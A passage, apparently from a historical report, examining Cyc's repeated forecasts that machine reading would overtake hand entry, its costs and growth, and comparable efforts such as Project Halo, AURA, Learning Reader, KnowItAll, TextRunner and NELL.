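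Lenat's view that counts of assertions are a red herring is a fair defence of Cyc's size. It doesn't help with the forecast that reading would come to take less effort than typing, because that doesn't depend on how anyone counts assertions.

The threshold is more revealing than the date. It fell from fifty million in 1989 to ten million in 1991. In 1995 Lenat recalled that the plan had been to write a critical mass of "a million axioms" by hand, after which the system could collect more through language understanding and machine learning. Cyc had just reached a million. The 1987 plan had also used the figure of a million, but for frames, each of which holds many assertions. Lenat's 1995 account applied the same number to a smaller unit, and by that account a project that was fifty times too small on the 1989 forecast was about the right size.

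By contrast, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha estimated in 1989–1990 that a million assertions covered about 0.1 percent of common sense. At that rate, all of common sense would take a billion assertions, and the 10 to 50 percent needed for reading would take 100 to 500 million. They nevertheless expected to reach that point by 1995, and thought that by about 2000 nobody would consider owning a computer without Cyc.

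By 1995 Lenat was writing that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. He contrasted this with the early 1980s, when others had been enthusiastic about language understanding and machine learning but his group had been pessimistic.

The 2001 forecast kept the sharp upward bend but changed its cause. In an interview that year, Lenat drew a graph of Cyc's knowledge that rose gently from 1985 to 2000 and then steeply, as thousands or even millions of people on the internet began adding to it. At a hundred million assertions, Cyc would know about as much as a typical person. The rest of the graph followed the 1987 plan. Only the volunteers were new, and they were a larger team entering knowledge by hand. If they had entered a hundred million assertions, that would not have shown whether a larger knowledge base makes a program a better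 reader, because the faster growth would have come from having more people typing.

The last forecast in the table is barely a forecast. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat said he was now selling Cyc more widely partly because of "the doneness of Cyc". He meant that most of what remained to be added belonged to specialties such as finance or oncology. A year earlier, he had described the knowledge pump as 95 percent primed, at 15 million assertions. If priming is proportional to size, it should have been complete at just under 16 million. Cyc had passed 25 million by 2021 and still did not learn mostly by itself from text.

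### Volunteers, web pages and parsed English

Lenat and his team left the MCC consortium in 1995 and formed Cycorp, which tried several ways to get assertions without having its own specialists write each one. In 2001 it released OpenCyc, a free subset made up mainly of the more general categories. Lenat planned to move everything into the public version over time, with a delay of 24 to 30 months. The company later offered ResearchCyc, a larger version for researchers.

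In 2005 Cycorp launched an online game called FACTory. Players judged whether statements were true, false or senseless, or said they did not know, and Cycorp scored each answer against the majority. According to Lenat, some people played for 50 hours a month. Liu could not find a figure for how many assertions the game produced. A Twitter account also posted nearly 16,000 statements between 2008 and 2011 and asked readers whether they were true. The last version of OpenCyc, a fragment of Cyc, came out in 2012. Cycorp withdrew it in 2017, explaining that people had been confusing it with Cyc itself. ResearchCyc ended around 2019.

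Cyc's attempts at reading are closer to what Lenat had forecast. Its language software worked in layers. The fastest looked for telling combinations of words. The next used templates, so from a sentence of the form "A was involved in kidnapping B" it would record A as the perpetrator and B as the victim. The slowest worked out the full grammar of a sentence and built a logical statement from it. Guha and Lenat reported in 1994 that the grammar component could properly handle about 75 percent of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*. When all the proper nouns were also in Cyc's knowledge base, the software could convert most of those sentences into logic about as well as Cyc's staff did.

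That result, which sounds close to success, came from the project's own staff. Twelve years later, in 2006, Kathy Panton and colleagues at Cycorp reported much weaker figures for a harder task. Their system searched for text, parsed it into logic and used the existing knowledge base to check the results. Human reviewers judged about 50 percent of the resulting sentences correct.

Whether 50 percent precision is good enough depends on what the reviewers would otherwise be doing. In one of Cycorp's government projects in the 2000s, data-entry forms that the software partly filled in from English let a lightly trained intelligence specialist enter up to 100 assertions an hour, or one every 36 seconds. If half of a reading program's output is wrong, a reviewer has to check two candidates on average to find one good assertion. The program would then beat the forms only if each check took less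 than 18 seconds, even if the program cost nothing. For a rule that takes 80 minutes to enter, each check could take up to 40 minutes, but programs of this kind extract simple facts, and the slow rules are mostly things that nobody writes down.

A 2009 experiment by Samuel Sarjant and colleagues came closer to the hoped-for loop. They used simple text patterns and the fact boxes beside Wikipedia articles to propose new assertions, and Cyc's existing knowledge to filter out those that didn't fit. This enlarged the common-sense knowledge in ResearchCyc by about 30 percent. The experiment would be stronger evidence about acceleration if the researchers had repeated it with half of the knowledge base removed, to see whether the filtering got worse.

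### What an assertion cost

Cycorp has never regularly published figures on Cyc's size and spending, so Liu compiled them from talks, papers and news reports. By 2022, Cyc had about 30 million assertions, after about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending. Liu found that the number of assertions had doubled about every six years, and that each assertion had cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. A person-year cost about $100,000 throughout.

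In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated the labour and money Cyc would need before machine reading could take over. The project has used ten times that labour and four times that money, and after nearly four decades it had still not reached that point.

The doubling time hides a good deal of variation. The counts that Liu collected for individual years give these rates:

| Period | Assertions at start | Assertions at end | Added per year | Doubling time |
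|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2001 | 1 million | 1.5 million | 83,000 | 10 years |
| 2001–2015 | 1.5 million | 15 million | 960,000 | 4 years |
| 2015–2022 | 15 million | 30 million | 2.1 million | 7 years |

Yearly additions accelerated, rising about 25-fold between the first period and the last. The previous section's equation gives exponential growth like this if reading speeds up in proportion to what the system knows. Cycorp could also have produced it by importing more ready-made data over the years or hiring more people. The percentage growth rate dropped after 2015, just when Lenat said that the pump was nearly primed.

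The fall in cost seems better evidence for the theory, because it is close to the quantity that the crossover depends on. If Cyc was learning more easily as it grew, each assertion should have become cheaper. But experience and better tools could also explain the fall, as they do in many industries. In aircraft manufacturing, the classic case, the labour per plane fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number built. Liu considers a sevenfold improvement over thirty years unimpressive, and impossible to tell apart from a learning curve of this kind.

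Data on cost over time could hardly distinguish the pump theory from a learning curve in any case. The pump theory relates cost to how much knowledge the system contains, and a learning curve relates it to how much the staff have produced. For Cyc these amounts are nearly equal, because the system contains what the staff have entered, minus whatever they deleted.

The timing fits neither explanation well. If the knowledge base doubled every six years, it would have grown about tenfold between 1990 and 2010. A learning curve like the one for aircraft would have roughly halved the cost over that period, and a working pump should have lowered it too. But Liu's figure stays at $5 until it drops around 2015, when Cycorp turned to commercial customers. Liu suggests that the new assertions were easier because a bank's business rules are already written down, unlike the everyday difference between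 fruits and vegetables. This effect could be large, given the gap between the 80-minute rules and the 36-second facts.

The size of the drop is uncertain too, because Liu's numbers don't add up. Fifteen million assertions at $5 and another fifteen million at $0.70 come to about $86 million, well short of $200 million. The later figure also implies spending of only $1.5 million a year, or 15 salaries, while Lenat put the company's staff at between 50 and 200. With 50 people from 2015 to 2022, the later assertions would have cost about $2.30 each and the earlier ones $11, a fivefold drop. With 100 people, the figures are $4.70 and $8.70, and the cost has not even halved. (These sums charge everything the company did to the knowledge base, including its work for customers.)

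A more direct test is whether a growing share of assertions went in without anyone writing or checking them, as would have happened if reading had overtaken hand entry. In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus wrote that games and language software had sped up the process, but that people checked each assertion by hand for whether it was generally true, how widely it applied and which contexts it belonged in. Cycorp had better tools for hand entry by then, and the fall in cost is consistent with that improvement but gives no sign that reading had overtaken hand entry.

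### Customers, and a lack of public tests

Cycorp survived by selling its services. It had its first substantial government contract in 1996. In 2005 Lenat said that about half of its revenue came from US government agencies and most of the rest from companies that wanted to search several databases with one query. He also admitted that the company had to follow the funding, and that perhaps half of the money moved Cyc in the direction he wanted. This partly excuses the missed dates, since much of the labour in Liu's total went to clients' problems.

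Two Cyc projects are publicly documented in detail. The Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008, contained more than 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. An analyst typed a question in fairly formal English, Cyc suggested several logical fragments that might match it, and the analyst clicked on the right ones. Cyc combined these into a query and returned an answer with its chain of reasoning. The Cleveland Clinic used a similar system to find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review gives "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" as an example of a doctor's query.

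The Cleveland project produced one of the better figures in Cyc's favour. Lenat said in 2019 that it had needed 120,000 new assertions, about half a percent of the knowledge base, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already there. If he was right, the general knowledge base was proving useful in new fields, as Cyc's founders had hoped in 1985. But the figure is Lenat's own, and nobody published a comparison with a system built for the clinic from scratch. It also concerns how Cyc used its knowledge rather than how it acquired it, and in both projects people still guided the translation from English into logic.

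Lenat himself had asked in 1995 how far users would get with something simpler that lacked common sense, and replied, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically." Twenty years later, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus found that there was still no systematic published evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Several organizations had run their own evaluations but kept the results private. Davis and Marcus made this criticism despite being sympathetic to Cyc's approach, and Marcus later wrote with Lenat.

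The Winograd schema challenge was an obvious test for Cyc. It uses pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat often used such pairs before researchers turned them into a standard test, and he regarded the challenge as a touchstone of real understanding. Liu found no published score for Cyc on it. A long search through Cycorp's publications also turned up no more than four examples of English sentences translated into Cyc's logic, all of them as simple as "Bill Clinton sleeps", which was one of the four.

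The lack of results doesn't show that Cyc would have failed. Companies have reasons to keep their methods secret, and standard tests may not suit a system that is meant to explain its answers. But without results, outsiders have only the company's word that the knowledge base had any particular effect. Some former employees, writing anonymously online, doubted that common sense made the commercial projects work, and said that staff often wrote special-purpose code to get the answers customers needed. At a 2018 meeting of expert-systems pioneers, Lenat described his company as "the last surviving large expert system company."

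### Lenat's later account

Lenat's view of Cyc's main problem changed over the years. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thinks Lenat at first saw it as how to search for correct inferences. In his last years, Lenat said the project had met about 150 technical obstacles and overcome them all by 1990, so what remained was to add more knowledge.

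His 2023 paper with Marcus, published shortly before he died, put more weight on language. Cyc still could not reliably turn ordinary English into logic, and the two considered ChatGPT and Google's Bard often better than Cyc at understanding English. They hoped that these chatbots could translate text into Cyc's logic, so that Cyc could finally learn from it.

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a large store of facts was most of what a program still needed to understand language. By 2023 Cyc had thirty million assertions, thirty times as many as in 1995, and Lenat was looking for help with language from systems that had started without such a store. One could still argue that thirty million was too few, since by the 1989–1990 estimate it would be only 3 percent of common sense. But anyone who argues this must also reject the thresholds from 1991, 1995 and 2015, all of which Cyc had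 passed.

Cycorp kept operating after its founder, Lenat, died. He had said in 2022 that it could stay profitable on commercial work alone, and in 2025 it was still advertising its technology as a complement to neural networks. That year Liu wrote to the company to ask who was running it, how large the knowledge base was, what a new assertion cost and whether Cyc had any results on public tests, but received no reply.

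## Translating textbooks and articles into logic

In the 2000s several other groups attempted deep reading, which means turning the full meaning of an English sentence into logical assertions that a program can reason with. They worked on narrow material, such as a few textbook chapters or some short articles about the heart, and published test scores.

### One sentence, step by step

Deep reading usually takes six steps:

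1. Parse the sentence, or work out its grammar.
2. Choose a sense for each word.
3. Resolve references, or decide which words stand for the same thing.
4. Map the result to the categories and relations of the ontology.
5. Merge it with what the knowledge base already contains.
6. Test the result by asking questions.

*Learning from Reading Syntactically Complex Biology Texts* (Mulkar, Hobbs and Hovy, 2007) uses the sentence "The heart is a pump that supplies blood to various parts of ..." as a worked example.

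The parser got the grammar wrong, which left gaps in the logic. With each thing numbered, the output was roughly this: the heart is thing 1; thing 2 is a pump; thing 4 supplies thing 3; thing 7 is blood; something goes to thing 9, which is various parts; and thing 8 is "of" a body. The output contained every important word, but nothing connected the heart to "supplies" or "supplies" to the blood. The program passed this to the reasoning engine, KM, as 12 short statements. KM recognized two of them and could not build a model of anything.

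Mulkar and colleagues fixed some of these problems with background knowledge. They wrote rules stating that a heart is a device, that blood is a fluid, and that "supply" can mean a device supplying a fluid, a device supplying a chemical or a fluid supplying a chemical. The program then looked for the interpretation that needed the fewest separate statements. A device supplying a fluid needed five, because the heart was already a device and the blood already a fluid. The other two senses needed six each. So the program picked the right sense and inferred that the heart supplies the blood. KM now recognized seven concepts and built models of "heart" and "supply".

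The repaired version still had errors. The heart was still thing 1 and the pump thing 2, so the logic did not state that the heart is a pump. It also did not connect the supplying to the parts, or the parts to the body. Mulkar and colleagues blocked the program from merging things that the text calls by different nouns, so that it would not treat a heart and a lung as one object just because both are devices. This safeguard would make the first error harder to fix, because "heart" and "pump" are different nouns for the same thing.

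Mapping text to the ontology is another source of error, because the program must use the relations that the knowledge base's builders chose. Peter Clark and Phil Harrison of Boeing gave examples from cell biology at the *First International Workshop on Formalisms and Methodology for Learning by Reading* (2010). A textbook describes the mitotic spindle, a structure in dividing cells, as "consisting of microtubules", which their knowledge base expressed as a "has part" relation. When the textbook also says that the spindle "forms", the program must choose the sense of coming into being over the one in "form a team".

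### How errors multiply

A sentence comes out right only if every step goes right. The accuracies below are invented.

| Step | Possible error in the heart sentence | Accuracy | Sentences still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | "Supplies" loses its subject and object | 90% | 90% |
| Choose senses | A fluid supplies a chemical | 90% | 81% |
| Resolve references | The heart and the pump stay separate | 85% | 69% |
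| Map to the ontology | "Parts" gets the wrong relation to "body" | 85% | 59% |
| Merge | The program confuses the heart with another device | 90% | 53% |

Each step is at least 85 percent accurate, yet the program gets almost half of the sentences wrong. If an answer depends on three sentences, all three are correct only 15 percent of the time. Testing the program with questions can expose some errors, but only those that affect an answer.

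The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. But a bad parse often causes later errors, so errors tend to cluster in the same sentences, and more sentences come out right than the calculation predicts. Later steps can also correct earlier errors, as in the heart example. Improvements at each step multiply too. If every step in the table reached 95 percent, 77 percent of sentences would come out right. This makes the hope of accelerating progress more plausible than it might seem, since extra knowledge would only have to make each step a little better.

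Mulkar and colleagues reported how their program did as the text became less familiar:

| Text | Help from people | Sentences KM could match to its ontology | Models built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 sentences used in development | Rules written for these sentences | 8 | 7 |
| 17 new sentences | About 15 more rules | 16 | 9 |
| 10 new sentences | None | 5 | 2 |

Matching is a looser standard than being correct, and even so the rate fell to half once people stopped helping.

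They also measured the effect of adding knowledge. They searched ten gigabytes of web text for sentences about the heart, found 118 usable ones, and wrote rules for 35 new verbs. On 22 unseen sentences, the number of statements that KM accepted rose 15 percent, from 304 to 350. The added knowledge improved reading, but people had written it, and the share of the program's output that KM accepted rose only from 62 to 63 percent.

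### Project Halo's chemistry exam

Project Halo began by testing something easier, whether a program could pass an exam if people did all the translating. Vulcan hired three teams for a six-month pilot that began in 2002. One team combined SRI International, a research institute in California, with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. The other two came from Cycorp and the German company Ontoprise. Each team had four months to encode the same 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, which covered quantities in reactions, reactions in water and chemical equilibrium. Vulcan privately intended to make the test hard enough to expose the technology's weaknesses.

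The test had 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The teams translated the questions into logic by hand, and a committee checked that the translations added no extra help. Three chemistry professors then marked the answers and the explanations.

| Team | General knowledge it started from | Who encoded the chemistry | Multiple-choice score | Time for the exam | Time after later changes |
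|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | A small library of general concepts | Engineers and four chemists | About 70% | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Ontoprise | None | Engineers | About 70% | 2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Cycorp | About 14,000 concepts from Cyc | Engineers | Just over 50% | Over 12 hours | 27 hours |

The other questions were harder. Over the whole exam, most graders gave each system more than 40 percent for correctness, with SRI slightly ahead and Cycorp slightly behind. If the systems could do equally well on the rest of the syllabus, they would get about a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, where the average student got 2.82.

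The pilot was a rare public test of a system built on Cyc, and it offers some evidence on whether general knowledge helps with a new subject. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the team could not show any measurable advantage from its size. The organizers expected Cyc to do well on a part of the exam that went slightly beyond the syllabus and called for a little common sense, but SRI did best on that part.

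This was not a clean comparison. When Cycorp's program could not find the right multiple-choice answer, it tried to rule out the wrong ones, and it sometimes returned several letters and got no credit. SRI also had chemists on its team, and the other two teams later said they would have wanted them too. Running Cycorp's system with and without Cyc's general knowledge would have been a better test, but like the Cleveland Clinic figure, it would have shown only how Cyc used its knowledge.

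The teams also drew up a shared classification of failures and used it to look for the cause of every lost mark. *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems* (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004) describes this classification. Often the engineers had encoded the wrong thing, missed an assumption that chemists take for granted, or chosen the wrong level of detail. Explanations were also weak. Cycorp's program built its English automatically from its chain of reasoning, and some explanations ran to more than 16 pages.

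All three systems failed badly on a few questions. One was about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. The systems had the facts but no method for comparing them. Another was to find the pH of a very dilute weak acid and judge whether the value was acceptable. The usual calculation gives a pH above 7, which would make the acid alkaline, so the program has to detect that the calculation doesn't work in this case.

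Each team spent about $10,000 per page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that rate a thousand-page textbook would cost $10 million.

### Letting scientists enter the knowledge

Vulcan wanted to cut this cost by having scientists enter the knowledge without AI specialists. DARPA had already worked on the same problem. Its High Performance Knowledge Bases program, which ran from 1996 to 2000, set out to show that teams could quickly build knowledge bases of more than 100,000 assertions and use them to answer questions. The Rapid Knowledge Formation program followed, aiming to let subject experts build knowledge bases themselves. It ran from 1999 to 2003, according to UT Austin's *Knowledge Representation & Reasoning*. One of the program's tests covered about ten pages of a biology textbook, with questions written for the test. In SHAKEN, one of the program's systems, users drew a concept as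 a diagram and the software turned the diagram into logic.

The team behind AURA, the system from Halo's second phase, adopted this approach. To enter a paragraph about cells, a biologist highlights it and underlines the important words. AURA suggests matching concepts, and the biologist creates any that are missing, such as "plasma membrane". The biologist then connects the concepts with arrows labelled "has part" or "is inside". The software converts the finished diagram into a rule that every cell has a ribosome, a chromosome and so on. Users have to ask a specialist to add any new kind of arrow.

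AURA's designers deliberately left out automatic reading. *Project Halo Update* gives three reasons: the project was hard enough already, the designers did not expect any automatic method to come close to the precision that exam questions need, and much of physics and chemistry is in equations and diagrams. More than two decades after Cyc's start, then, a well-funded team with the textbook already on screen judged that typing was still the better way to get the knowledge in. (Aristo, Halo's successor, later drew much of its knowledge from text.)

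BBN Technologies, a research company, ran the evaluation. The experts in the first group had worked with AURA's developers for months. The second group, mostly graduate students, had 20 hours of training and about 120 hours to enter the material. People with four hours of training then asked the system the questions in simplified English.

On all the new questions, the experts' knowledge bases scored 47 percent in biology and 18 percent in chemistry. For comparisons between users, BBN and SRI picked 50 questions per subject that suited AURA's abilities. In biology, the scores on these rose with the hours spent:

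| Who entered the biology | Hours | Score on the selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained student | 120 | 21% |
| The same student | 300 | 60% |
| Expert | 120 | 60% |
| Expert | About 600 | 76% |

Much of the student's improvement, which looks like acceleration, may have come from her own growing skill. She said the extra time had given her a much better understanding of AURA and of how to enter knowledge. The expert, who already had that understanding, gained only 16 points from five times as many hours. In a later trial, three biologists in India shared the work and reached 75 percent on all the new questions, well above the SRI expert's 47 percent.

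These results suggest that hand entry had become much cheaper. The biology section had 44 pages, so 600 hours is about 14 hours a page. At $50 an hour, the rate implied by the cost of a person-year at Cycorp, a page would cost about $700 instead of $10,000. The comparison is rough because the lower figure leaves out the cost of developing AURA and the subjects differed. Cheaper hand entry also puts the crossover further off.

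Neither phase of Halo measured whether existing knowledge made new knowledge easier to add. The evaluators could have checked whether later pages took less time to encode than earlier ones, but *Project Halo Update* reports only total hours and exam scores.

### Programs that did the reading

While AURA's team avoided machine reading, some of the same researchers were working on it in another project. *Learning by Reading*, UT Austin's web page about that project, states much the same hope as Lenat's, that a program with only general knowledge and a pile of relevant texts could "bootstrap itself to a state of domain expertise".

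*Learning by Reading* (Barker, Agashe and colleagues, 2007) describes the prototype, Möbius, which combined existing programs for parsing, interpretation and knowledge storage. It started with about 700 general concepts, such as Enter and Container, and the researchers added ten more, such as Pump and Muscle, to help with texts about the heart. They tested it on about 80 short texts about the heart and a few "confuser" texts on other subjects. They planned to compare what it extracted with what human readers got from the same texts, as a baseline for later systems. Such a baseline does not show whether a program reads better as it learns.

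Learning Reader, a program from Northwestern University, started with much more knowledge because its designers built it on ResearchCyc. In *A Prototype System that Learns by Reading Simplified Texts*, Forbus, Riesbeck and colleagues (2007) gave it 62 stories about the Middle East, which they had rewritten in short, simple sentences and labelled by topic. The program matched phrases against patterns, such as "event occurred in place" for "an attack occurred in Baghdad". It then checked whether the knowledge base already contained such an attack before adding a new one.

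Forbus and colleagues asked the program about 870 questions before and after it read the stories. They also tested two ways of drawing further conclusions from the new facts, one using Cyc's existing rules and the other adding guesses by analogy with similar events.

| Stage | Questions answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 87 | 0 |
| After reading | 320 | 1 |
| With conclusions from Cyc's rules | 434 | 3 |
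| With guesses by analogy as well | 525 | 48 |

The program learned very accurately from text, although people had simplified the text first. Combining what it had read with Cyc's existing rules produced 114 further answers. About half of the answers added by analogy were wrong.

A separate comparison comes close to measuring how much reading improves as a system gains knowledge about language. Forbus and colleagues ran the reader on the same stories with about 1,000 phrase patterns and again with about 28,000, nearly all of them derived from ResearchCyc's knowledge about language. With the larger set, the number of assertions per story rose from 16.9 to 22.5. The share of sentences that produced any assertion rose only from 43 to 47 percent, and each story took almost 14 times as long to process.

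Going from 1,000 patterns to 28,000 is nearly five doublings, so each doubling yielded about 6 percent more assertions. If reading speed were proportional to knowledge, each doubling would have yielded 100 percent more. The extra patterns were probably worth more than this figure, because the researchers had picked the first 1,000 to suit these particular stories, but they did not report whether the additional assertions were as accurate as the rest.

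The experiment also varied only the program's knowledge of phrases, whereas reading added facts about people, places and events. Even a large gain from knowing more phrases would therefore not have shown that what the program learned by reading helped it read. Forbus and colleagues did not test whether the early stories made the later ones easier to read. The program also made errors, and in one run it classified Sudan as a member of the military. Forbus and colleagues asked whether errors would die out or grow as a program kept learning from its own reading, but left the question to future experiments.

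Clark and Harrison tried to use existing knowledge more directly, with a biology knowledge base of about 2,000 assertions from Halo. Their program treated each new sentence as a question. Given a sentence that described the mitotic spindle as "consisting of" microtubules, it searched the knowledge base for any relation between the two, found "has part", and took this to be what "consisting of" meant. It also used 12 million paraphrase rules, such as that "X is found in Y" implies "X is inside Y". Another program had learned these rules by comparing the contexts in which phrases occur.

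This method works best on sentences whose content the knowledge base already contains. For new facts, the program relied on about 100 hand-written rules and ordinary statistics about word senses, though it could attach the new parts of a sentence to the familiar ones. This suggests a limit on the feedback Lenat hoped for, since the knowledge helped least with the facts worth adding. Clark and Harrison presented the program as a possible way to suggest to a human engineer what to add.

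### DARPA's Machine Reading program

DARPA paid for early work on Learning Reader and for a similar prototype at Cycorp, which Curtis, Baxter and colleagues describe in *Methods of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System*. In 2009 DARPA started the much larger Machine Reading program. BBN received $29.7 million to help build a system that would supply reasoning programs with knowledge from ordinary text, according to Speech Technology's *BBN Technologies To Teach Machines To Read*. SAIC received $13 million to run the evaluations. Defense Industry Daily reported that the tests would get harder over five years and would include learning general rules from text and processing large amounts of the web.

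The program's goal was narrower than Lenat's. UT Austin, which took part, explained that the aim was to succeed at a task that needed some of a text's contents, rather than to capture those contents in general-purpose logic. This made progress easier to measure, but a team could do well by tuning its system to each task, even if the system didn't get better at reading as it learned. The program seems to have published no measurement of whether a larger knowledge base improved later reading.

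The work ended two years early. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) lists $20.5 million for machine reading and reasoning in 2011, $24.4 million in 2012 and nothing for 2013. It mentions the end of the machine-reading effort but gives no reason, so the cancellation is weak evidence about whether the approach was failing. In December 2012 BBN won another $16 million under DEFT, a new DARPA program. Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA program language, text comprehension awards funding to Raytheon BBN Technologies* (2012) describes DEFT as an effort to build better tools for exploring and filtering text, including for information that the text implies but doesn't state.

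## Extracting facts from the web in a self-training loop

A deep-reading program has to interpret each sentence correctly, because a textbook may state a fact only once. On the web, many pages state the same fact in different ways, so a program can skip the hard sentences and use an easier one. From about 2004, researchers at the University of Washington and then at Carnegie Mellon University used this idea to build systems that extracted shallow facts, checked them by repetition, and trained on their own output.

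Etzioni agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of knowledge. His lecture on web extraction, *We KnowItAll*, used the heading "In the Knowledge Lies the Power" and listed Cyc under manual knowledge engineering. In another lecture, he disagreed with Lenat about where to begin, concluding that knowledge acquisition has to be automatic.

### Checking facts by counting

The first of these systems was KnowItAll, which Etzioni, Cafarella and colleagues described in *Methods for Domain-Independent Information Extraction from the Web* (2004). A person gave it the names of some classes, such as cities and films, and it combined them with eight general patterns. For cities, one pattern became the search query "cities such as". If a page contained "tours to cities such as Paris, London, and Berlin", KnowItAll took the three names as candidate cities.

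Patterns like this also pick up nonsense. Banko and colleagues give the example of "Garth Brooks is a country singer", which fits the pattern "X is a country". KnowItAll therefore checked each candidate by counting search results:

score = pages with the name in a telling phrase ÷ pages with the name

A phrase suggesting that Liege is a city might be "city of Liege". Dividing the phrase's hits by the number of pages that mention the name keeps famous names from scoring well just because they are common. KnowItAll used several phrases for each class, since any one of them can mislead. DFKI's *Machine Reading & Open Information Extraction* (2011), lecture slides based on Etzioni's, lists 286 hits for "Canada and other cities", against 980 for the same phrase with Atlanta. The Canada hits may come from text like "Toronto, Canada and other cities". But "cities such as Canada" had only 7 hits,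 against 5,860 for Atlanta.

The slides also contain a simple formula for how repetition adds confidence. If a pattern is right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then a candidate that appears in k different sentences is correct with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.9, one sentence gives a probability of 0.9 and two give 0.99. In the slides' example, New York and Tokyo each appear twice after "cities such as" and score 0.99. Africa appears once and scores 0.9, the same as Paris. The formula also doesn't account for how much text the program has searched. Two appearances in ten sentences are good evidence, but in 50,000 sentences they could easily be two mistakes.

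In its first major run, KnowItAll extracted more than 50,000 facts about cities, states, countries, actors and films. Etzioni and colleagues then had it use these facts to find more. It learned new patterns from the text around known examples, such as "headquartered in" for cities. It also looked for subclasses. Few pages call anyone a "scientist", but once KnowItAll had learned that physicists and geologists are scientists, it could search for "physicists such as". This alone brought in over 2,500 scientists, more than ten times as many as before. These two methods and a third, which extracted items from lists on web pages, together increased the number of facts 4-fold to 19-fold, depending on the class, while precision stayed high.

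Here knowledge did make reading more productive, and the gain was large. But it was one round of improvement, and the subclasses of "scientist" soon run out. The researchers, who had also designed all three methods, did not report whether a second round would have added nearly as much. KnowItAll's practical limit was how many queries per minute it could send to other companies' search engines.

### TextRunner and the call for machine reading

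In 2006 Etzioni and his colleagues Michele Banko and Michael Cafarella published a short manifesto calling on AI researchers to take up machine reading, which they defined as the automatic, unsupervised understanding of text. The DFKI slides write the task as a formula:

R(C) + B → B′

Here R is the reading program, C is a collection of text, B is what the system already holds, and B′ is what it holds after reading C. Using B′ as the next B creates the loop that Lenat had forecast, but without the decade of hand entry beforehand.

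KnowItAll still needed a list of relations. TextRunner, the group's next system, was the first to do open information extraction, which needs no such list. It first ran a slow parser on a few thousand sentences and used general rules to label the resulting extractions as good or bad. It then used these labels to train a fast classifier that needed no full parse, and ran the classifier once over the whole collection. TextRunner would extract the triple (Kafka, born in, Prague) from "Kafka, a writer born in Prague, wrote The Metamorphosis".

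*TextRunner* (Yates, Banko and colleagues, 2007) reports that the system processed 133 million sentences in under 68 hours of processor time, or more than 500 sentences a second. On ten common relations, it found about as many correct facts as KnowItAll, and its error rate was 12 percent, compared with KnowItAll's 18 percent.

Reviewers judged 80.4 percent of a sample of TextRunner's triples correct, but only after setting aside the malformed ones. According to the DFKI slides, TextRunner extracted 11.3 million triples from nine million pages. About 3.5 million were malformed and made no sense, such as (demands, of securing, border). Of the remaining 7.8 million, one million named particular things, such as (Oppenheimer, taught at, Berkeley), and 88 percent of these were correct. The other 6.8 million were general statements, such as (fruit, contain, vitamins), and 79 percent were correct.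 If the malformed triples are counted as errors, about 55 percent of all the triples were correct.

A later TextRunner run on 120 million pages produced over 500 million triples, more than 16 times as many assertions as Cyc had in 2022. But the two totals count very different things, because a TextRunner triple is three strings of words, with no ontology to connect "Edison" to "Thomas Edison" or to let an inference engine use "born in".

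Banko and colleagues also ran TextRunner on more than a billion pages and found that it extracted more facts, with higher precision. It improved because more facts appeared often enough in the larger body of text to be confirmed. This differs from Lenat's mechanism, where a system reads better because it knows more. A system that relies on repetition can improve as long as its owners can find more text, even if nothing it has learned helps it read.

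Banko and colleagues expected web search in the following decade to combine information from many pages, cutting complex tasks from hours to minutes. They also imagined a fact checker that would underline in blue a schoolchild's mistake about the capital of North Dakota, much as a spell checker marks a misspelling.

Facts that few pages mention remained a problem. The DFKI slides list the real Dave Shaver of Pickerington and the fictional Ronald McDonald of McDonaldland among the mayors that TextRunner found only once or twice. To address this, the group used a statistical model of the contexts in which words appear. Shaver appears in the same kinds of sentences as well-known mayors, and Pickerington in the same kinds as well-known cities. When the model re-ranked the triples for "headquartered", the precision of the top ten rose from 40 to 100 percent.

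Poon, Christensen and colleagues made this a general plan in *Machine Reading at the University of Washington*. A system would start with the facts that the web repeats most often and use them to work out the rarer ones. For example, it could combine "kale contains calcium" with "calcium helps prevent osteoporosis" to infer that kale helps prevent osteoporosis, which no page states. Poon and colleagues also predicted a "positive feedback loop" in which useful answers would attract users, whose corrections would improve the system and attract more users. In 2001, Lenat had expected something similar from Cyc's volunteers.

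They acknowledged a trade-off between scale and depth. On a set of biomedical papers, one of the group's deeper systems correctly answered three times as many questions as TextRunner, and another six times as many, but neither could process nearly as much text.

### How NELL trained itself

NELL, short for Never-Ending Language Learner, put the self-training loop at the centre of its design. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, led the project, and the program started on January 12, 2010. Its developers called its assertions "beliefs". For the first run, Carlson and colleagues gave it 123 categories and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each, and two billion sentences from the web. It then repeated four steps about once a day:

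1. Look at the text around known examples and learn patterns from it. Known drinks, for instance, yielded "cup of aromatic X".
2. Use the patterns to find new candidates.
3. Promote the candidates with the best support to full assertions.
4. Retrain on the enlarged knowledge base and start again.

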